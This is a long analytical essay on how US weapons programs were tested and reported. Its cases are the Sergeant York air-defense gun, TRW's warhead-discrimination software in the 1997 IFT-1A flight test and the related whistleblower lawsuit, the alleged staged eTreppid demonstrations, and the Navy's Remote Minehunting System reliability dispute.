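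The contract's warranty held Ford to a result. If the gun missed its technical specification, Ford had to correct the design at no increase in price, which was unusually strict for the time. But the warranty relied on a developmental test under controlled conditions, and Ford owed nothing for problems that appeared only in a simulated battle.

### The shoot-off

The two companies delivered their prototypes to Fort Bliss, Texas, in June 1980. The prototypes were so unfinished that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration, and the competitive test ended about two months late. By most accounts, General Dynamics' gun destroyed 19 targets and Ford's destroyed 9.

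Ford won anyway, partly because of how the Army scored the shots. Both companies had fired some shells with proximity fuses, which set off a shell when it gets close to the target. According to the Department of the Army study, which draws on the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, the Army's Ballistics Research Laboratory counted the explosions of Ford's proximity shells as direct hits that ensured a kill. It disqualified all of General Dynamics' proximity shots because that company had used a non-regulation fuse.

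Each ruling could be reasonable on its own, since a shell that explodes close to a helicopter may well destroy it, and an army has reasons to insist on its own fuses. But both rulings came after the shooting, and both helped the same company. Price and potential for improvement also mattered, so the raw score doesn't show that the Army chose the wrong gun. GAO explicitly declined to question the choice, but objected that neither gun was ready. In January 1980 it had recommended waiting for durability tests before choosing, and the Pentagon replied that the results would probably be similar for both prototypes.

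### Buying on schedule

Ford was supposed to fix the faults found in the shoot-off before the check test began in November 1981. Henry Connor, a senior GAO official, later told the Senate that it had not fixed all of them by then (Connor, 1984). GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress* (1982) warned in February that a reliable assessment was not yet possible, and that the evaluations would not be ready until the first production decision was due. Army and Pentagon officials supported the production order, saying the gun met most of its performance requirements and was making enough progress.

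Next came a seven-month government test of reliability and durability, which the Army postponed from February to May 1982 to give Ford more time. Ford then tried three times to show that its prototype was ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Overview* (1983) reports that the radar fire control was unreliable, a display failed intermittently and the ammunition feed performed badly. In a cold chamber, the computer became erratic below 25 degrees Fahrenheit and the hydraulics leaked. The Army's test agencies declared the prototype unsuitable for testing and recommended stopping. The Pentagon said this was because parts of the prototype were nearly worn out after two and a half years of constant testing, and because it lacked features planned for the production model.

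The Army placed the first order that month. Ford and the Army's project manager, who headed the program office, jointly directed a smaller set of reliability tests in place of the Army's test agencies.

Someone later called the Pentagon's fraud hotline about the May 1982 decision and alleged that the Army had withheld unfavorable information, overstated the gun's lethality by 300 percent and misrepresented its reaction times. The inspector general, Joseph Sherick, told a Senate hearing in 1984 that the operational test data needed for the decision had not existed when the Pentagon's review council met. The Army had instead presented developmental test data in a way that made them look like operational data. Sherick also considered the kill and engagement figures overstated, though he doesn't endorse the 300 percent figure in the testimony quoted in the Department of the Army study. The complete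 data arrived in November, six months after the order.

Before the second order, GAO asked the Pentagon to make the project manager write a formal assessment of the reliability tests, so that someone would be accountable for it. GAO expected that the manager would not let the role of program advocate bias the report. Defense officials said they saw no need for a formal document because the Army assessed the gun continuously.

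A year later, GAO's *The Army Needs More Comprehensive Evaluations* (1984) reported that the Army's project manager rated the gun's many technical problems as low risk, but the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, which evaluated developmental tests, saw an extremely high risk in exercising the contract options before the performance tests were complete. The Army exercised them anyway. The project manager also had one of four seats on the panel that decided which failures in operational testing counted against the gun.

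Congress received even less detail. The Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles in one durability test. It fired about 3,600 rounds because time ran out, and drove less than 300 miles because the gun kept breaking down. Connor found that the data sheet for Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer test events than planned. This was true, but it left out how little the gun had been driven and why. The clearest case of selective reporting in the program therefore came from the Army rather than from Ford.

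### Five days of testing in 1984

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late, and began testing it against 26 performance specifications. By Ford's count, the gun met 18 of them. It had failed or only partly met some of the other eight, and Ford had not yet analyzed the rest. Those eight included classifying targets with the search radar, reacting in time and hitting aircraft that flew without maneuvering, which are most of what an automatic anti-aircraft gun is for. Ford reported this while the third option was still open, which is evidence that it did not hide every bad result.

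The Under Secretary of Defense for research had told the Army not to use that option until it had solid results from a realistic test. The Army's Operational Test and Evaluation Agency ran one that summer, using three production guns over five days. The test took place at Fort Bliss according to Connor, but at White Sands, New Mexico, according to the Department of the Army study. Soldiers took a short training course beforehand, and Ford handled maintenance, repairs and some of the data processing.

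The Army agency found that the crews did well and that the guns hit moving targets and tracked several aircraft at once, even with some jamming. But the guns had trouble keeping up with M60 tanks, which were older and slower than the tanks they were supposed to accompany. They also did worse against jamming at longer distances and broke down too often. GAO judged the test inconclusive because it was too small and not realistic enough.

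The gun's slow reaction was a more serious problem. The Army's limit was eight seconds, but figures given to the Senate that year showed reaction times of 10 to 11 seconds against hovering helicopters and 11 to 19 seconds against airplanes. Shells took seven seconds to reach a helicopter four kilometers away, so they would arrive after 17 or 18 seconds, two or three seconds later than the specification allowed. Senior Army officers responded that the eight-second limit did not represent modern combat and that the measurement should not have included waiting time. They may have been right about modern combat, but the Army had set the requirement itself, and they disowned it after the gun missed it.

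In September 1984 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger removed the next year's production money from the budget and postponed further orders until the Army had tested the gun properly. Congress later approved money to keep the program alive. According to Time, Weinberger could release it only by certifying that the gun met or exceeded its contract specifications, so the next payment formally depended on a result for the first time since the shoot-off.

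### The same trials, scored several ways

The production test ran from December 1984 to May 1985 at three sites and checked the gun against its contract. The gun met 141 of 163 specifications. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 missed specifications particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures instead of the required 260, and the whole weapon ran for 21 hours instead of 37. Two of the missed specifications involved correctly identifying certain incoming objects, and the details are classified.

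The operational test ran from April to June and simulated battles at two sites. It produced 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. The Army had decided beforehand that the Sergeant York would count as effective if a force it defended lost at least 27 to 36 percent fewer vehicles to air attack than a force defended by the Vulcan.

The Army's Combat Developments Experimentation Center evaluated the results first. It worried that 51 trials with widely varying conditions were too few, so it gave more weight to the more than 1,200 occasions on which a Sergeant York could have engaged an aircraft. The gun was ineffective by that measure. This method uses more data, but occasions within the same half-hour battle are not independent.

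The Operational Test and Evaluation Agency kept to the agreed comparison but dropped trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat to the force. This further reduced a number of trials that the center already thought too small. The agency concluded that the gun met the effectiveness standard, but acknowledged the standard's limitations. On August 22, a team in the office of the Secretary of the Army officially concluded that the gun was significantly better than the Vulcan, with some shortcomings to correct. The team's verdict did not mention the standard's limitations.

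GAO observed that the Army's findings had become more favorable at each level. The Pentagon objected that these were not three separate levels of review, that the center had produced only a quick first look, and that the later evaluators had better data. That could explain why the conclusion changed, but not why the warning about the measure used disappeared.

The operational test office used the same data and found the gun ineffective. It accepted that the Sergeant York was a marginal improvement on the Vulcan, but the force the gun was defending still suffered heavy losses. The Army accepted that the gun was ineffective against helicopters hovering at long range. Their findings overlapped, but the Army judged the gun by whether it beat the Vulcan, while the test office judged it by whether it protected the troops. This was mostly an honest disagreement about how to score the gun, and a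 decision-maker needed both answers.

The reliability results left less room for argument. The Army wanted the gun ready for use 90 percent of the time. The Army agency measured 64 percent at best, and estimated 33 percent when it included time spent on administration and waiting for parts.

The gun's defenders objected to the range at which helicopters could attack in the 1985 test. The contract called for a range of four kilometers, but pilots playing the Soviet side could hover and fire from up to six kilometers away. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the Army considered this threat largely theoretical, because Soviet pilots would struggle to hit anything at that distance given Europe's hills and clouds. Pentagon officials overruled the Army and made six kilometers the standard. Ford had never promised to meet that standard, so it could have delivered what it sold and still failed.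 But the longer range doesn't explain the gun's breakdowns or its slow reactions within four kilometers.

### The reflectors, the fan and the reviewing stand

Many people remember the Sergeant York for a few stories that made the program look ridiculous or crooked. Most of these stories are based on a real event, but the conclusion people draw from it is less well supported.

In February 1982, at a demonstration for American and British officers at Fort Bliss, the gun swung toward a reviewing stand. Technicians worked on it, but it then fired into the ground 300 yards ahead and never successfully engaged a target that day. Ford's program manager said that washing the vehicle the day before had fouled the electronics. Easterbrook asked whether it ever rained in central Europe. The story is reasonably well documented, since Ford acknowledged the malfunction, but one bad demonstration is weak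 evidence about the gun's average performance.

The evidence for the latrine fan story is weaker. According to the Department of the Army study, which again relies on Easterbrook, a gun locked onto a latrine fan during a performance test in November 1982, after the first Sergeant Yorks had come off the production line. But Ford did not deliver a production gun until March 1984, so either the date or the description is wrong. The event is plausible, since the radar detected movement and a spinning fan might resemble a rotor. In August 1985, *Scrapping the York gun*, an editorial in the Christian Science Monitor, treated the joke as a finding when it said that the weapon had at one stage threatened latrines more than enemy aircraft, but there is no support for treating a single incident as a pattern.

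In the limited test of 1984, the Army had no suitable hovering helicopter to shoot at, so it fixed a drone in the air and turned its rotors with electric motors. When the radar couldn't find the drone, testers attached reflectors to strengthen the echo, and it took four before the gun picked it up. Easterbrook compared this to testing a bloodhound on a man covered in steaks. The use of reflectors is documented, but whether it was cheating is disputed. Adding reflectors made the test fairer if the drone's echo was weaker than a real helicopter's, but four may have made it too strong. The study gives no measurement of either echo. Still, adding reflectors one at a time until the gun succeeded is a poor way to find the right number.

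The most serious accusation was that the Army had staged the gun's kills. In the spring of 1985 the Army released film of drones blowing up, and reporters concluded that the shells had missed and someone on the ground had set off explosives. The drones did carry charges, and a range safety officer did detonate them. But Major Jose Aguirre, an Army lawyer who watched the test, said the officer destroyed the drones for safety after the gun had hit them and knocked them out of control. That is a single account from inside the Army, but it fits ordinary range practice, and the study treats the reporters' version as wrong. The claim of faked hits is unsupported, although blowing up a damaged drone does make it harder to establish how badly the shells had damaged it.

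### How much the deadlines explain

The option dates explain much of why the orders of 1982 and 1983 were placed, and a deadline can have this effect without anyone lying. Sherick concluded that the need to decide in May had taken priority over waiting for the data. GAO found that officials had given the favorable prices too much weight, and the Pentagon agreed that the options had put pressure on them. Army officials had themselves argued that a delay would waste a good price.

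But a deadline alone does not explain why nearly all the mistakes were optimistic, since an office with half its data could just as easily be too pessimistic. The Army's Patriot missile is a useful comparison because the Army bought the first production missiles under cost-reimbursement contracts. In the summer of 1982, the Patriot's project manager said that the operational tests planned for early 1983 were no longer necessary. The missile then did poorly in developmental tests, and the Army had to stop the operational ones. Project managers in the Army programs that GAO studied rarely rated any problem as high risk. GAO blamed the pressure to stay on cost and schedule, and did not think the managers were deliberately deceiving anyone. The Sergeant York's options probably made an existing habit of optimism worse.

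The option deadlines explain even less of what happened in August 1985. Weinberger had already postponed the third option, so the Army was no longer rushing to meet its deadline. But the whole program was now at stake, and the Army's official interpretation of the test was still the most favorable one available.

The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System under a similar arrangement, also with production options, and fielded it only four months late. GAO attributed this partly to the rocket system being simpler, since it did not have to find moving targets, and partly to a second operational test that the Army had scheduled before the decision on full production. The original plan for the Sergeant York had no such test until after the full-production decision.

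There were signs of something worse than optimism, though none shows that anyone falsified a test result. The Army came closest to deception when it presented developmental data as if they were operational. The inspector general also found that Ford had obtained subcontracts for $84 million less than the prices it had shown the government, but the Army disputed the figure, and the finding concerned costs, not tests. Prosecutors charged General Dynamics with misallocating costs on its losing prototype but dropped the case in 1987. At least six Army officers reportedly retired to jobs at Ford Aerospace during the program, and shortly after the production award Ford hired the former director of the tests at Fort Bliss. Testers who might later want a job with the developer have a reason to be generous that is separate from the contract's payment terms.

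### Cancellation

Senior Army officials made a last attempt to save the program, or at least to end it slowly. On August 22, the day the Army presented its favorable evaluation, they warned Weinberger that an abrupt halt would be uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). Weinberger cancelled the gun five days later because the tests had shown only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons that did not justify the additional cost, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Jack Krings, the first director of the operational test office, said that the gun had not adequately protected friendly forces in simulated combat.

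The government had spent $1.8 billion and received 64 guns, about $28 million per gun. Weinberger expected to save $3 billion by stopping the program. The Army was right that stopping suddenly would be messy, and seven months later the Los Angeles Times described scrap heaps of parts that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The government and Ford did not sign a final settlement until February 1989. The settlement reduced Ford's losses on the program, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) concluded that Weinberger had apparently done the company a favor.

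## Missile-defense software for telling warheads from decoys, and the whistleblower's lawsuit

The Sergeant York's computer had to distinguish helicopters from other moving objects. In the 1990s the Pentagon paid for software to make a similar distinction in space, where an enemy missile might release a nuclear warhead along with balloons and other decoys. The defending missile would carry a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys a warhead by ramming it. A kill vehicle can hit only one object, so its software has to identify the warhead.

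In 1990 the Pentagon hired three companies to develop competing kill vehicles and planned to use the best. It dropped Martin Marietta in 1994. That left Hughes, later part of Raytheon, and Rockwell, whose kill-vehicle work passed to Boeing in December 1996. TRW, a subcontractor on the Boeing team, wrote the software for picking out the warhead.

Boeing had a cost-reimbursement contract, so the Pentagon paid for the team's work whether or not the software succeeded. The team had more to gain from the next stage, in which the winner would supply the kill vehicle for a national missile defense. Program officials said they never meant the 1997 flight test to decide the competition, but a company that could say its software had found a warhead in space was better placed to win.

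Most of what the public knows about that test comes from two overlapping reports that GAO published on the same day in 2002, both with the main title *Missile Defense*. The report for Representative Edward Markey concentrates on the flight and its data. The report for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman also covers the lawsuit that Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, had brought against the company.

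### How the software chose

Boeing's sensor measured the infrared radiation from each object in view. TRW's software reduced each object's signal to a few numbers, called features. It compared these with reference data, the features engineers expected from a warhead and from each kind of decoy, and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. The reference data came from computer simulations. TRW ran 1,000 of them for the 1997 test.

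The method therefore depends on someone knowing in advance what the enemy's decoys look like. Nichols Research, which advised the project office in charge of Boeing's contract, ran the software through 48 simulated attacks in 1997, and the software met Boeing's requirement in 45. But Nichols had given the software perfect information about the features it would encounter, and had used only the simple decoys that the Pentagon expected from "nations of concern" before 2010. Nichols didn't simulate the more complicated set of decoys used in the flight test.

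Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed, told GAO that warheads and decoys probably look different in infrared. He thought the hard part was predicting the differences accurately enough to use them.

### The flight of June 1997

On June 24, 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), a rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys. This early developmental test was meant to show whether the sensor worked in space and to collect data, and did not include an attempt to hit the warhead. Just before the flight, program officials also decided to test whether TRW's software could find the warhead in the recorded data afterwards.

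An obstruction in the gas flow kept the sensor's cooling system from working properly, so the detectors ran 20 to 30 percent hotter than intended. The power supply added electrical noise, which the sensor often registered as objects, so the false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's limit. The software that removed background noise sometimes removed the targets too, because the heavy rocket turned too slowly for it.

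Boeing and program officials knew about the cooling problem before launch, and Boeing had already decided not to judge the sensor by most of its own requirements. GAO hired experts from Utah State University to assess the effect of the heat. They found that it shortened the detection range by about 7 percent and made brightness measurements less precise, especially in one of the two infrared bands, but that these effects were not extreme. They did not study whether software could still tell a warhead from a decoy with these measurements.

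The software's tracking component also wasn't ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand, and Boeing passed the processed signals to TRW. False alarms could have overwhelmed an automatic tracker. Even if the software chose correctly, it had only classified signals that a person had already sorted, which is much easier than what a kill vehicle would have to do alone.

### What the contractors reported, and when

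Boeing and TRW described the test to the project office in four documents over seven and a half months.

| Date | Document | New information |
|---|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | Briefing charts | The sensor detected the targets, and the software distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys |
| August 22, 1997 | Full report | The sensor's performance was "excellent", but it had cooling and power-supply faults, lost data and a high false alarm rate |
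| December 11, 1997 | Briefing | The sensor was less likely than expected to detect a target, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and one object rose sharply in the software's ranking near the end |
| April 1, 1998 | Revised addendum | TRW had analyzed only about a third of the target signals, and a module for filling gaps in the signals had not worked as designed |

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations. Officials from the project office and Nichols said they had heard about all the problems in meetings in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of what was said. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon and the contractors called its report irrelevant because the Pentagon had since chosen a different design.

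The August 22 report described the faults in its main text, but its summary called the performance of every part of the sensor "excellent" and its operation normal. An official who read only the summary would have been misled. When GAO asked Boeing to justify "excellent", the company answered that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data at that temperature. That may be true, but Boeing was praising the sensor for coping with a fault.

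The August report stated that the sensor had met its requirement for the probability of detecting a target, but the December briefing put that probability below expectations. Boeing's chief scientist later said that the observation time had been too short to determine it accurately.

The most important disclosure, that TRW had used only a third of the signals, came last. Readers couldn't judge the claim that the software had found the warhead without knowing this. Boeing submitted the April addendum after questions from the project office, Nichols and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon unit investigating Schwartz's accusations. The record doesn't show whether the contractors would have put the information in writing if nobody had asked.

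The project office also did not tell others in the Pentagon what the contractors had reported orally in August. Its deputy manager told GAO that this was because the office was responsible for the contract. The office considered the problems normal for an early test and easy to correct. Competition had also weakened its oversight, as it had with the Sergeant York, because officials were afraid of helping one company more than the other. The office had an engineer at Boeing who could watch but not give technical direction. It relied on Boeing to supervise TRW, and Boeing believed it had to check only that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable.

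### The missing seconds

The sensor collected signals for about 54 seconds. TRW's analysis and a later government review of it covered 17 of those seconds, according to *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007), a Pentagon-commissioned inquiry into that review.

Most of the excluded signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals kept dropping out. TRW had designed its software to abandon an object after a long enough gap in its signal and start again, so Boeing focused on the period after the temperature settled. Few people dispute that the early data were poor.

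The final seconds are more contentious. Schwartz alleged that TRW left them out because the software was then choosing a decoy. The government reviewers said TRW stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found from the data that TRW had also left out several seconds from before that point. Boeing said instead that the images had begun to streak as the sensor flew past the objects, and that this would not happen to a kill vehicle heading straight for them. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the data without streaks.

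The April addendum covered a few more seconds, during which a decoy rose in the ranking but the mock warhead stayed first. An analysis for Godfrey later found about 7 additional seconds of useful data, with the same result. Some critics thought that as many as 11 seconds were usable and that the software would have ended up choosing the decoy. Two of the government reviewers replied that the extra seconds didn't matter, because a kill vehicle would have committed to the warhead before the 11 seconds began.

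Boeing and TRW chose the window after the flight, when they could see the data, and they had an interest in the result. Every exclusion may have had a good technical reason, but a rule written before launch, such as "use all signals until the first object leaves the view", would have avoided most of the argument.

TRW also changed the model that produced its reference data. According to the December briefing, the change gave the mock warhead more weight and led the software to select it. Adjusting a model to fit new data is ordinary engineering, but data used to adjust a classifier can't provide independent evidence that it works. Godfrey similarly distinguishes experiments, where trying several algorithms on the same flight data might be acceptable, from the verification of a finished system, where it generally is not. IFT-1A was an experiment, and Godfrey found that the government's and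 contractors' statements that it had demonstrated the software's ability seemed "overly broad" and that the data did not fully support them.

### What Schwartz alleged

Schwartz joined TRW as a senior engineer in September 1995 and helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, a proposed addition to the software. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an object's position, from noisy measurements. TRW hoped to use one to extract more features from the infrared signals. In February 1996 Schwartz reported that the filter couldn't do this and demanded that TRW tell Rockwell and the Pentagon. TRW fired her in March, and she sued in April, more than a year before the flight.

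The evidence on this first allegation is mixed. In November 1996 Nichols concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software. But Nichols had reconstructed the filter from documents, because the project office was limiting contact with the contractors during the competition. In 1998 Nichols spoke to TRW's engineers, corrected two differences in the design and found that the filter could perform well against simple threats. TRW had already removed the filter in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it.

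Schwartz widened the suit as the program went on. A magistrate judge's order, *United States ex rel. Schwartz v. Trw, Inc* (Chapman, 2002), summarizes her sixth amended complaint, which accused TRW and Boeing of knowing that the technology was "fundamentally flawed", falsifying data, limiting what they disclosed to the government and rigging a flight test. TRW denied manipulating the flight data improperly. GAO's findings of late disclosure and vague favorable wording are much milder than Schwartz's allegations.

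### The False Claims Act

Schwartz sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf against a company that has cheated it. The current law covers a company that knowingly submits a false bill, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. A statement is material if it could influence the decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Wang v. FMC Corp.* (1992) that the Act punishes lies, not honest scientific mistakes.

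A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the money if the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it doesn't. If TRW had cheated the government of $10 million, for example, it would have owed $30 million before penalties, and Schwartz, suing alone, could have received $7.5 to $9 million. But Army lawyers told GAO that fewer than 10 percent of these suits succeed without the Justice Department.

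The Act is easiest to apply when payment depends on a specific fact. If a contract pays $1 million for eight hits and the company reports eight after scoring six, both the false claim and the government's loss are clear. Boeing's contract required only its "best efforts". The Justice Department asked the Army command that managed the contract whether it would have paid Boeing's bills if the contractors had misrepresented the software. In February 1999 the command replied that it did not consider the bills false, and it cited the best-efforts standard. Reimbursing costs gave the contractors less reason to distort any one test, but it also made distortion harder to punish.

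The government's own knowledge can be a further obstacle. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays in full while actually knowing that a company has broken a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. That ruling could have helped Boeing and TRW had it come earlier. The project office said it had known about the problems since August 1997, and the Pentagon kept funding Boeing's kill vehicle until mid-2000, later as a backup. Schwartz could have answered that one small office knew and did not tell the rest of the department. But a program office may tolerate serious problems to keep its program alive, and under this rule its tolerance helps protect the contractor.

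### Reviewers who started from TRW's data

In deciding whether to join the suit, the Justice Department relied mainly on two technical reviews. Nichols did the first, but the lead criminal investigator doubted that a company already working for the program could be objective. The heading of a court order in *U.S. ex rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc* (Paez, 2000) shows that Schwartz eventually made Nichols a defendant too. At the investigator's request, the program office got the second review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing group of advisers from government-funded research centers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory each supplied two of the five scientists, and the fifth worked for the Aerospace Corporation.

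In January 1999 the Phase One team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that TRW had described the flight results accurately. The scientists wrote their own versions of the software's main steps and obtained essentially the same ranking as TRW. They ran these versions on signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, covering the same third of the data, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's simulations. The work was a fair check of TRW's calculations, but it could not reveal a poor choice of data or a mistake the contractors had made earlier in the processing.

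GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. A better test would have been to run the software on the raw flight signals. Nichols already had both, and its engineers thought they could run the test within two weeks of getting the remaining information they needed. They never did, citing limited resources. GAO did not run the test either, because it lacked the engineers and computers.

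The Phase One team called the software fragile, because a mismatch between the expected and actual signals could badly reduce its performance. The team also predicted success in the first interception test if the targets deployed as expected. That prediction was never tested. Boeing, which had taken charge of integrating the whole missile-defense system in April 1998, chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own, despite the favorable reports of 1997.

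Officials at the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the reviewers were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and that a balanced panel would have included known skeptics. The program official who requested the review said he had wanted people who already understood the subject and could finish in a month or two, but the review took about eight months.

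The Justice Department declined to join the suit in March 1999. The Army's legal agency had also advised it to stay out, citing conversations with the investigators. The lead investigator told GAO that his team had not recommended this, and the Army attorney on the case had read neither technical review. The investigator still believed that the contractor had misrepresented its software, and asked for a second panel. The director of the missile-defense organization refused, saying the matter had been studied enough. Godfrey criticized the investigator for relying mainly on technical advice from Schwartz, who had a strong interest in the outcome.

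### Postol's charges and the replies

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of missile defense, heard about the suit and did his own analysis. In May 2000 he wrote to the White House that the contractors and the program office had tampered with the flight data to hide that the simplest decoys could defeat the system. He also claimed that officials had cut the number of decoys in later tests to conceal the weakness. The FBI investigated and reported in 2001 that the tampering claim was unfounded. It regarded the system's ability to recognize a warhead as a matter of scientific dispute, not a crime.

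Officials had planned nine objects for the first interception tests, but they used only a mock warhead and one large balloon. An expert panel had advised them to show that they could hit a simple target before adding complications, which is a sensible way to develop a weapon. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine objects, while Boeing and TRW recommended four, four months after reporting that their software had picked out the warhead. They said that some decoys might not deploy properly, and one balloon had only partly inflated in June. Their recommendation shows limited confidence in the software outside expected conditions, but it does not show that anyone had falsified the earlier result.

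Postol then accused the Phase One team of fraud. Because MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, MIT had to deal with the accusation. According to *Report to the Provost* (Canizares, Dinneen and colleagues, 2006), the MIT professor who conducted a preliminary inquiry wrote in his first draft that he had found no evidence of misconduct. After two detailed responses from Postol, he recommended a full investigation of six unresolved questions, including why the team had examined only part of the data and why it had not mentioned the state of the sensor. In 2003 the Missile Defense Agency refused to let MIT's investigators see classified documents, and the matter stalled for nearly three years.

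The Pentagon finally appointed its own investigator, Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's office for basic research. Godfrey interviewed nearly 50 people and found no research misconduct, which under federal policy requires fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes honest error. He thought the team should have discussed the sensor's faults, and he called its overall verdict on the software "generous". But he accepted the two Lincoln scientists' explanation that they had written for about ten people who already knew about the sensor. He also rejected Postol's argument that the flight signals contained no regular oscillation for a Kalman filter to find, after a new check of the data found one.

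Postol told The Tech (2007), MIT's student newspaper, that the investigation "basically verifies every allegation I have made". The investigation confirmed several of the omissions he had complained about but rejected the charge of fraud. It did not settle the case against TRW and Boeing, because Godfrey's instructions excluded the contractors' conduct. One of GAO's investigators had accused GAO of suppressing evidence that the contractor manipulated data, which GAO strongly denied.

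### How the lawsuit ended

In January 2000, Paez disqualified Schwartz from suing on the government's behalf and dismissed the first of her claims, but she filed amended complaints and the case continued. In 2002, TRW and Boeing asked for classified documents, which the government conceded were relevant to both sides. It withheld 38 of the 40 documents Boeing sought from federal agencies.

Chapman ruled that the government couldn't rely on the word "classified" alone. To use the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep military secrets out of court, the head of the department must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. A judge then decides, sometimes without seeing the documents, whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger to national security. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out, no matter how much either side needs it. Chapman gave the government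 60 days.

The Pentagon, whose own program faced the allegations, claimed the privilege in January 2003. The court dismissed the suit later that year, partly because of that claim, without a trial on the main allegations. The Missile Defense Agency also cited the claim when it turned away MIT's investigators.

Berman and Grassley had sponsored the 1986 amendments that strengthened the False Claims Act, and they objected. Congressman Howard Berman's *Congressman Berman and Senator Grassley Warn Ashcroft Against Misuse of State Secrets* (2003) argues that GAO had published an unclassified report after a Pentagon review, so a court could hear at least some of the allegations safely. This is persuasive for the question of what the contractors disclosed and when, since GAO had already printed the dates. It is less persuasive for the question of whether the software worked, which depends on the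 signals themselves. (Berman also said that GAO had verified many of Schwartz's allegations, which goes further than GAO did.)

A later Supreme Court decision has made such arguments harder. Under *United States v. Zubaydah*, apparently public information can remain privileged if the government has never confirmed or denied it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege*. A report that the Pentagon had cleared would be a stronger basis for such an argument than a press leak. Schwartz also lost a separate suit against Raytheon. In *Schwartz v. Raytheon Co* (2005), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal because she had not shown that the parties could argue the case without secret material.

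### Allegations of a staged demonstration

Dennis Montgomery co-founded eTreppid Technologies, a company in Reno, Nevada, that won government contracts in the early 2000s. He said that his software could recognize weapons and other objects in video. After he fell out with his business partner in 2006, people at the company made a cruder accusation, telling the FBI that he had rigged demonstrations for military visitors. They said that an employee in another room pressed a key at a signal to make the image of a weapon appear on the visitors' screen.

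Montgomery maintained that the software was real. Prosecutors did not charge him over the demonstrations, and no court has found that he staged them. Secrecy also hindered the lawsuits between the former partners, because the government invoked the state secrets privilege. Montgomery later sued the journalist James Risen for libel over a book that described the software as a hoax. In 2016 a federal court in Washington ruled against him because he had not produced the software or other evidence that it worked, but it did not find that he had faked it. An appeals court upheld the ruling the next year.

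If the account given to the FBI is true, the visitors could have exposed the trick by running the software themselves, with their own video, on a computer cut off from the rest of the building. A test like that would not have settled the argument over IFT-1A, because TRW's software existed and produced the ranking that TRW reported, and the Phase One team got essentially the same answer when it repeated the analysis. To find out whether the choice of data had made the software look better than it was, someone had to run it on the signals TRW had left out.

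## The Remote Minehunting System: two counts of the same failures

In the autumn of 2013 the Navy tested an uncrewed minehunting vehicle off Florida and reported that it ran for 192.5 hours between serious failures. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) scored the same trials and got 31.3 hours. The requirement was 75 hours, so the vehicle passed easily by the Navy's count but failed badly by DOT&E's. DOT&E is independent and reviewed the hours and failures itself, whereas the reviewers of TRW's software had worked from data the contractor chose.

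### The vehicle and its score

The Navy wanted the Remote Minehunting System to keep sailors out of minefields. Lockheed Martin built the vehicle, a seven-ton diesel craft that traveled mostly submerged, and Raytheon built the sonar it towed. A Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship with interchangeable equipment, would carry two vehicles, launch them and recover them. The vehicle could search beyond the horizon without an operator steering it. It stored its sonar recordings on a removable hard drive. After it returned, sailors searched the recordings for objects that might be mines, a step the Navy calls post-mission analysis.

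A vehicle that breaks down in a minefield is worse than having none, because someone has to retrieve it. The Navy and the test office both measured reliability as the mean time between operational mission failures, M = T / N, where T is the operating time and N is the number of failures serious enough to spoil a mission. If failures occur at a steady rate, the chance of finishing a 14-hour sortie without one is e^(−14/M). That chance is 83 percent at the required 75 hours, 93 percent at the Navy's figure of 192.5 hours, and 64 percent at the test office's figure of 31.3 hours.

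### What depended on the number

The Navy started the program in 1993 and ordered eight production vehicles between 2005 and 2008. It suspended the operational test in 2007 and cancelled the next one in 2008 because the system was still too unreliable, according to DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)*. By the end of 2009 the average cost per vehicle, including development, had risen 80 percent above the 2006 plan. Under the Nunn-McCurdy law, an increase that large forces the Pentagon to justify a program again or end it.

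The Department of Defense's *PARCA Root Cause Analysis for the Remote Minehunting System (RMS) Program* (2010) attributes the increase to a smaller planned order, an unrealistic cost estimate and poor management by the government. Officials had known about the reliability problems since 2005 but still paid Lockheed to build vehicles to a set design, for which the government had accepted responsibility. The program office approved Lockheed's technical drawings after individually reviewing fewer than 10 percent of them. The Navy bought eight vehicles under those terms, and they didn't meet its reliability requirement.

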